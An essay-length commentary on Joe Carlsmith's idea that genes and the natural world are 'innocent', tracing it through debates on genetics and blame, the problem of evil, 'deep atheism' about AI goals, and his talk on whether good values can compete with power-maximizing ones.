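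People who think that body weight is genetic tend to blame others less for it, but believing that violence is genetic can have the opposite effect. Harden described to Literary Hub a study in which the psychologist Susan Gelman and her colleagues asked participants to imagine conceiving a child with donated sperm and then learning that the donor was tall, spoke French or had committed murder. The researchers asked how likely the child was to be the same. Participants who thought that violence could be inherited also wanted harsher punishment for crime, perhaps, Harden suggested, because they thought such offenders were more dangerous or less able to change. In Nautilus' *The Bad Seed and the Problem of Blame*, she said that people often reclassify a condition from "bad" to "biological", but that they can't easily do this with violence because there is a victim.

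Carlsmith warns readers not to excuse guilty people on the grounds that their genes are innocent. Harden's examples suggest that many people make the opposite mistake about violence and take a person's genes as proof that the person is thoroughly bad. The image of the innocent gene could help correct this, since a variant that raises the risk of aggression is not itself wicked and so cannot pass wickedness on. But the same examples suggest that thinking about genetic causes will not by itself make people more merciful.

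Harden calls her own position broadly that of P. F. Strawson, and sets it against that of the biologist Robert Sapolsky, who by her account thinks it as useless to be angry at a murderer as at the sky for raining. She agrees that luck profoundly shapes what everyone does. But people have to live together, and she thinks they can't stop mattering to one another in the ways that resentment and guilt express. She mentions paper wasps, among other animals, to show that humans don't need to be exempt from biology before they can hold one another to account. (This doesn't make a cheating wasp guilty, of course, because animals can enforce cooperation without any idea of desert.)

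She wants to give up the wish to make wrongdoers suffer. One of her examples is Norway, which gave Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people, the maximum sentence of 21 years. The sentence can be extended if he is still dangerous. Undark's *How Genetics Shapes Our Ideas About Vice and Blame* (2026) quotes her call for "punishment with forgiveness", which is close to what Carlsmith finds in *King Lear*.

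Sapolsky could answer that people may have no right to blame one another even if they can't stop. Strawson's reply to this kind of objection was that the reactive attitudes are part of human life as a whole and need no justification from outside it. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answers the objection or avoids it.

Reviewers also disagree about Harden's book. *Natural Election* (Basile, 2026) began with a Scottish soldier who told the early geneticist William Bateson that his lecture was "Scientific Calvinism", because it made life sound as predestined as salvation. *Correctional facility* (Fortun, 2026) defended Harden as thoughtful about the limits of her science. Another reviewer, Jill Leovy, argued that discrimination, segregation and the low rate at which police solve violent crimes do more than genetics to explain why so many Black men are in prison. Harden agreed,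 and said that genetics can't explain racial disparities because race isn't a genetic category.

### Innocent drives

In *the innocent self*, Richard Ngo applies Carlsmith's changes of view to a single person. We usually see people as agents pursuing their goals. On closer inspection, their behaviour seems to come from emotional needs that pull in different directions, much as the lion's behaviour comes from its genes. Ngo suggests going a step further and seeing those needs as innocent, surrounded by ways of influencing behaviour that have built up over time.

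Carlsmith connects this with Internal Family Systems, a therapy that Richard Schwartz founded in the 1980s. Schwartz told Kseib (2021), in *These parts will fight to the end to protect you*, that the mind naturally consists of "parts", or sub-personalities, which trauma can force into damaging roles. Therapists call the hurt parts exiles and often picture them as children. Other parts, called protectors, develop to shield them. For example, someone who feels like an impostor may angrily reject all criticism.

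The step from innocence to care is easier here than with genes, because an exile, as the therapy describes it, craves love, which a gene cannot do. But the step depends on the therapy being right about the mind. McAllen (2025), in *Trauma's New Look*, asked whether the method is a science or a scam. Ngo treats it as one useful frame among many, and admits that part of him finds it the height of naive optimism, given that natural selection shaped people to kill to survive. He still argues, quoting the saying "hurt people hurt people", that when people in rich countries today are harsh, it is mostly because they are unhappy or insecure.

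One commenter replied that people differ greatly in how much hurt they pass on. Some stay generous when treated unfairly, while others turn violent at once. The commenter suspected that much of this difference is genetic, and asked whether it was sensible to call all these people innocent. If "innocent" means only that nobody chose their temperament, it applies equally to the violent and the gentle. But the objection does weaken Ngo's account of why people are harsh, because it implies that similar hurts can lead to very different behaviour.

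Another commenter thought that "all men are created evil", arguing that animals kill without having been hurt and that some rich children are callous despite having everything. On this view, goodness comes from cultural rules, such as the one against killing, which people first adopted out of necessity and then learned to care about. A further commenter took a middle position, arguing that empathy is natural but favours some people over others, and that culture makes it more impartial. "Evil" is the wrong word for a callous infant or animal, for the same reason that "guilty" is the wrong word for a lion. The first of these commenters makes a better point in suggesting that a cruel person may have no underlying desire for compassion.

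### Condemning the process

John Stuart Mill judged nature far more harshly than Carlsmith does. In "Nature", published posthumously in 1874, he wrote that nature does every day nearly everything that people are hanged or imprisoned for doing to one another. He was arguing against the advice to follow nature. If "nature" means everything that happens, he argued, people can't do anything else, and if it means whatever happens without human interference, copying it would be monstrous. Mill also concluded that if a good God made the world, that God can't be all-powerful. Someone who believes God started evolution on purpose does have an agent to question, and Carlsmith's argument about genes doesn't clear that agent of blame.

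The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, gave a lecture called "Evolution and Ethics" in 1893. He said that human conscience, revolted by nature's moral indifference, "should have found the illimitable macrocosm guilty". He concluded that a society makes moral progress by combating the process that produced its members, not by imitating it. George C. Williams, a biologist whose work Dawkins built on, returned to the lecture in 1988 and thought Huxley had been too mild. He argued that natural selection maximises short-sighted selfishness, and charged it with gross immorality.

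Most of the conflict between this and "the whole thing is innocent" disappears once we separate judging that something is bad from blaming something for it. An earthquake that kills thousands of people is terrible, but it isn't a crime. Huxley's "guilty" goes with a complaint about indifference, which we would expect from a process without a mind. Williams wrote of the process's "boundless stupidity", and something boundlessly stupid doesn't know what it is doing. His charge makes sense if it means the results are appalling and any person who produced them deliberately would be wicked. Carlsmith can accept all of that, since he speaks of love despite the harm and never says the harm is small.

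Huxley and Williams, however, regard nature as an enemy, while Carlsmith thinks it might be something to love. This needn't lead them to act differently, because people can fight a disease without hating it. Williams might worry that people who love nature will be slower to oppose what it does. Carlsmith could answer that resenting something that isn't aware of it mainly harms the person who feels the resentment, as it seems to have harmed some of Dawkins's readers. Which attitude makes people act better is partly a question for psychology, and neither Williams nor Carlsmith offers evidence that would settle it.

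## How the idea returns in Carlsmith's later essays

In *Loving a world you don't trust*, Carlsmith (2024) recalls the gene essay directly and extends its claim from genes to the whole world. His other later writing on nature, mistrust and competition doesn't discuss innocent genes, so readers have to draw most of its connections with the essay themselves. But that writing helps clarify two things he had left vague: what kind of love he meant when he spoke of loving something despite its harm, and whether such love is safe.

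### Affirming a world that contains horrors

The problem of evil usually concerns believers in a perfectly good, all-knowing and all-powerful God, who have to explain why God allows so much suffering. In *Problems of evil*, another essay from Hands and Cities, Carlsmith argues that a version of it also troubles people who have no such belief. He noticed that the believers who felt the problem most strongly often didn't doubt that God existed. After his wife died of cancer, C. S. Lewis feared that God was real but not good. Dostoyevsky's Ivan Karamazov accepts that he may one day see why the suffering of children was just, but he still returns his ticket to heaven. Carlsmith thinks evil threatened their love of God more than their belief in him.

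Many people who don't believe in God feel something like that love towards reality as a whole, and Carlsmith calls this attitude "existential positive". In his terms, an attitude is more "existential" the more of reality it covers. A visitor who sees a man suffering in hospital may be upset for that man, take his suffering as a sign that society is sick, or conclude that existence itself is poisoned. The last response is "existential negative". Carlsmith illustrates the positive attitude with the poet Allen Ginsberg, who declared everything holy, including body parts that most people consider profane.

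Ginsberg doesn't have to explain why anyone created cancer. But if everything real is holy, so are genocide and dementia, and the worst possible world would be holy too if it existed. We normally affirm one thing in contrast to another, so affirming everything is hard to tell apart from indifference.

Carlsmith doesn't claim to solve this, but he finds a possible model in the psychologist Erich Fromm's 1956 distinction between "father love" and "mother love". Any parent can show either, so Carlsmith also suggests calling them "assessment love" and "acceptance love". Assessment love is given for meeting a standard, while acceptance love doesn't depend on the child's merits. Following a suggestion from Katja Grace, Carlsmith thinks of acceptance love as loyalty rather than approval. A loyal mother may see exactly what her son has done wrong and be pained by it, but she doesn't give up on him.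 G. K. Chesterton asked for similar loyalty to the universe, which he compared to a family's fortress that the family has less reason to leave the more miserable it is.

Some readers on LessWrong were unimpressed. One compared the proposal to Stockholm syndrome, saying that we persuade ourselves reality is good because we can't leave it. That misses the point about loyalty, because a loyal mother needn't think her son is good. Another said he was stuck with reality and asked why it would matter whether he loved it. This is harder to answer, because a mother can help her son by visiting him in prison, but nobody can visit reality or abandon it. Loyalty to the world seems to make a difference only if it means staying committed to the creatures in it and trying to improve their lives.

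Loyalty helps the gene essay by explaining how someone could love a thing while seeing all the harm it does. But a mother can be just as loyal to a guilty son as to an innocent one, so if this is the love Carlsmith had in mind, the genes' innocence isn't what justifies it.

### Deep atheism

In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (January 2024), Carlsmith discusses people who look at the same horrors and conclude that they shouldn't trust the world at all. The essay belongs to his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can do. An "Other" is something with a nature of its own that lies outside one's control, such as an animal, an alien or an AI system. Carlsmith calls reality itself the first Other, because we all find ourselves in a world we didn't make. In the series, he asks when people should be gentle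 towards Others and when they should try to control them. As a warning about gentleness, he gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears and professed his love for them until one killed and ate him.

Carlsmith uses "shallow atheism" to mean rejecting only a perfectly good, all-powerful God. He thinks the suffering of wild animals is the simplest argument against such a God. Human freedom, which believers often give as God's reason for permitting evil, can't explain why deer burned to death in forest fires millions of years ago. Deep atheism goes further by holding that, without a good God who made everything, people have no guarantee that anything is good, even in some way they can't see.

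Carlsmith uses a box of sand to explain what deep atheists should expect. Suppose someone shakes the box and looks inside. If only a sandcastle counts as good, the result will almost certainly not be good, though it will usually be neutral rather than bad. If anything except a sandcastle counts as good, the result will almost certainly be fine. People who care only about avoiding suffering are in the second position, because most arrangements of matter don't suffer. So how pessimistic deep atheists should be before looking at the world depends on what they value. Carlsmith adds that evidence should soon replace these guesses.

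Much of Carlsmith's evidence resembles what distressed Dawkins's readers. Wasp larvae eat living caterpillars from the inside, and old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. He also checks one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade selected beetles for small populations. Yudkowsky had written that the adults took to eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith looked up the paper and found that these beetles were on average less cannibalistic than the unselected ones, and he found nothing about females. A reader replied that the small populations differed in ways the averages didn't show. Some had become more cannibalistic, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Yudkowsky had therefore overstated the result, but it still supports his point that selection can produce a small population by gruesome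 means as well as gentle ones.

As Carlsmith reads him, Yudkowsky thinks that intelligence finds the best way to reach a goal but can't supply the goal. On this view, intelligence alone won't lead a being to do what is right, though many people hope it will. Humans got their basic goals from nature, and an AI gets its goals from however people happen to train it. In an October 2024 lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith gave the example of a chess engine, which will keep playing chess rather than start helping the meek, however good it becomes. Someone who mistrusts nature therefore has no reason to trust an AI just because it is intelligent, and greater intelligence makes an AI more dangerous if its goals conflict with ours.

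This conclusion depends on a disputed view of ethics. If moral truths were like mathematical ones, any intelligent being might discover them, and perhaps act on them. Carlsmith doubts this, but he is less certain than some deep atheists he knows. In the lecture he also pointed out that the argument applies to people as well as machines. If a small difference in values becomes disastrous once a superintelligence acts on it, people might have to fear superintelligent versions of their own mothers and best friends.

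Another reader of the deep atheism essay objected that trust and distrust are social emotions, so anyone who distrusts nature is still treating it as a person. Carlsmith can answer that by "trustworthy" he roughly means likely to turn out well. In that sense, a skater can distrust thin ice while considering it innocent, and Carlsmith can distrust nature without blaming it. But the objection applies to some of his language. He calls Nature "a terrible Mother" who eats her babies, and readers could absorb resentment from that image, as he once did from Dawkins's selfish genes.

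### Nielsen's more hopeful view

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, finds the idea important but the name misleading, because someone who believed in a cruel God would deeply mistrust the universe without being an atheist. Nielsen is an atheist, but he calls his position "optimistic cosmism". He grants that the universe as a whole looks indifferent or even hostile. He is surprised that it allows tiny physical systems, such as people, to understand their surroundings and make them better. Bodies have immune systems, societies have courts, and several billion people can expect to live past seventy. We can easily imagine universes in which no creature could understand or control anything.

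Carlsmith could accept nearly all of this, because a universe can permit good things without reliably producing them. Nielsen also says that the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his optimism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised the possibility that civilisations tend to discover a technology that destroys them. If so, the openness to understanding that Nielsen admires would eventually lead to the loss of the good it made possible.

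Nielsen also wonders whether friendliness and hostility are parochial ideas, a quirk of how some animals evolved. A shark has little that we would recognise as friendliness, and an amoeba has less. He asks whether what the wasp does to the caterpillar is bad or only seems terrible to us. These doubts support Carlsmith's view that nature isn't cruel, since cruelty requires a certain kind of mind, but they are a less convincing reason to doubt that anything bad has happened. If the caterpillar can feel pain, being eaten alive is bad for it, whatever humans think.

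### From innocent genes to an innocent world

In *Loving a world you don't trust*, the last essay in the series, Carlsmith is largely sympathetic to deep atheism as a view about what to trust. But he separates trust from love, since parents can love their five-year-old son without trusting him to manage their money. Two people can also agree about how dangerous the universe is and feel very differently about it. The horror writer H. P. Lovecraft felt dread, while the astronomer Carl Sagan felt wonder. Carlsmith places himself near Sagan. He has less sympathy for a speaker he once heard at a student atheist club, who suggested that ultimate frisbee could fill the place of religion.

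He also puts limits on existential positive, while Ginsberg's "everything is holy" seems to have none. He writes that people can love those trapped in hell but not hell for what it is. He reveres this world in particular, and he admits that nobody yet knows how the good in it compares with the bad.

Carlsmith then lists innocence among the attitudes that let people love a flawed world. He returns to the gene essay's picture of genes as blind patterns and says that the point generalises, "at least, conditional on atheism". If no mind created the world, everything in it ultimately comes from something that can't be good or wicked. Someone angry with an enemy can trace the causes of the enemy's behaviour back through body, neurons, genes and atoms until there is nothing left to blame. At that point "the bottom falls out", as it did in the gene essay. Carlsmith feels some part of himself relax,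 and he finds the world easier to love.

In the first essay, Carlsmith already thought that "the whole thing is innocent", but he was thinking of the living world and said nothing about a creator. The later claim also covers atoms and physical laws, and it follows from the same premises, provided that the source of the world has no more will or knowledge than a gene. "Atheism" is a slightly loose name for this condition. In *Problems of evil*, Carlsmith mentions firmly secular people who take seriously the idea that intelligent agents created our universe. If programmers were running it as a simulation and knew about the starving elephants, we could blame them, whether or not we called them gods.

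Something can come from an innocent source without being innocent itself. Carlsmith addresses this in a footnote, saying there is an art to seeing through things in this way without denying accountability, agency or responsibility. He also called it an art in the gene essay, and he still doesn't explain how to practise it. He adds that people should see through themselves too, which makes it harder to use the method only on others.

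Carlsmith connects his view with what Yudkowsky wrote after his brother Yehuda died at nineteen. Yudkowsky said he would call the universe evil if any sentient mind had permitted such a thing, but he didn't believe one had. He was still furious, and wanted to remake a world in which such deaths happen. Both think no one is ultimately to blame. The thought calms Carlsmith but left Yudkowsky as angry as before, so believing that the world is innocent evidently isn't enough to make a person love it.

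Carlsmith doesn't regard that anger as a mistake. He thinks the piece about Yehuda may be the best thing Yudkowsky has written, and he names smallpox as the kind of enemy people are right to fight. This partly answers Williams's likely worry that people who love nature will be slow to oppose what it does, since Carlsmith, at least, wants them to do both.

### Forgiving people who knew

The gene essay left open whether lions could be guilty, since Carlsmith grouped them with humans as agents. In 2024 he mentions only humans, on the grounds that they know about the pain they cause. He notes that Jesus came to forgive people rather than to declare them innocent.

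Carlsmith's main example comes from Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*. Roy Cohn, a lawyer who helped send Ethel Rosenberg to the electric chair, is dying of AIDS in hospital, and her ghost comes to see whether she can forgive him. She finds she can only enjoy his misery. Cohn dies without repenting. His nurse, Belize, then asks Louis, who also hates Cohn, to say Kaddish, the Jewish prayer for the dead. Louis can't remember the words, so Ethel's ghost speaks them and he prays with her. They both end by calling Cohn a son of a bitch. Neither has changed their mind about what he did, but they mourn him as part of a larger tragedy.

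In this scene, as at the end of *King Lear*, the danger has passed. Carlsmith concedes that forgiveness is easier after a victory and can seem the wrong response while evil is winning. He is less careful when he suggests that we extend to others whatever grace we hope to receive from future generations, "And so, too, unto God". By God he means reality as a whole, which on his own account cannot be forgiven, just as genes cannot. A widow whose husband drowned might say she has forgiven the sea, meaning that she is no longer angry with it.

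### Genes and "locusts"

Deep atheists are also wary of competition. In the Stanford lecture, Carlsmith explained that they don't expect good results from letting agents fight for dominance, because power wins such contests and isn't the same as goodness. He examined this worry more closely in July 2025, in a public talk in San Francisco on whether goodness can compete. He didn't mention the gene essay there, so the comparison between the two is a reader's.

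Carlsmith first imagined a rival that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, a stock example of a worthless goal. An agent with good values might compete with it on equal terms by copying its strategy, gathering resources just as ruthlessly and then using them for something better. The two could also agree not to waste resources that both want. He then imagined agents with "locust-like" values, which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even paperclips, would be reluctant to copy them, and it couldn't bargain with them because the burning is what they want. Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require people to stop such values from becoming powerful, although the control this would take also frightens him.

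Genes can produce similar waste, though unlike Carlsmith's locusts they have no goal. The lethal allele in the earlier example spreads until 64% of offspring die, and no one could negotiate with it either. Carlsmith remarked in the talk that competition seems to need something agent-like on both sides, since we wouldn't say that two colliding rocks are competing, but he also listed evolution as a kind of competition. These remarks are consistent if the competitors are animals, or if as-if agency is enough, but they don't fit the picture of genes as passive snags.

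Someone in the audience asked whether locusts would need to be intelligent, since a simple blight might consume a galaxy just as well. Carlsmith agreed this was possible but thought intelligence would help in a contest against clever rivals. The difference matters for blame because a blight would be as innocent as a gene, while a superintelligent locust would have aims, as a lion does, and could also understand what it was destroying. Philosophers disagree about whether such understanding is enough to make a person guilty if moral reasons don't move them, which is how some philosophers describe psychopaths.

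During the questions, Carlsmith said he regretted the word "locust" because it implied that these beings were pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead. He had ended the talk by reading "Witchgrass", a Louise Glück poem in which a weed tells a gardener that it is not the enemy and that the flowers would have died anyway. He said he wanted to give weeds a voice, though he had just argued for keeping the most dangerous ones out of the garden.
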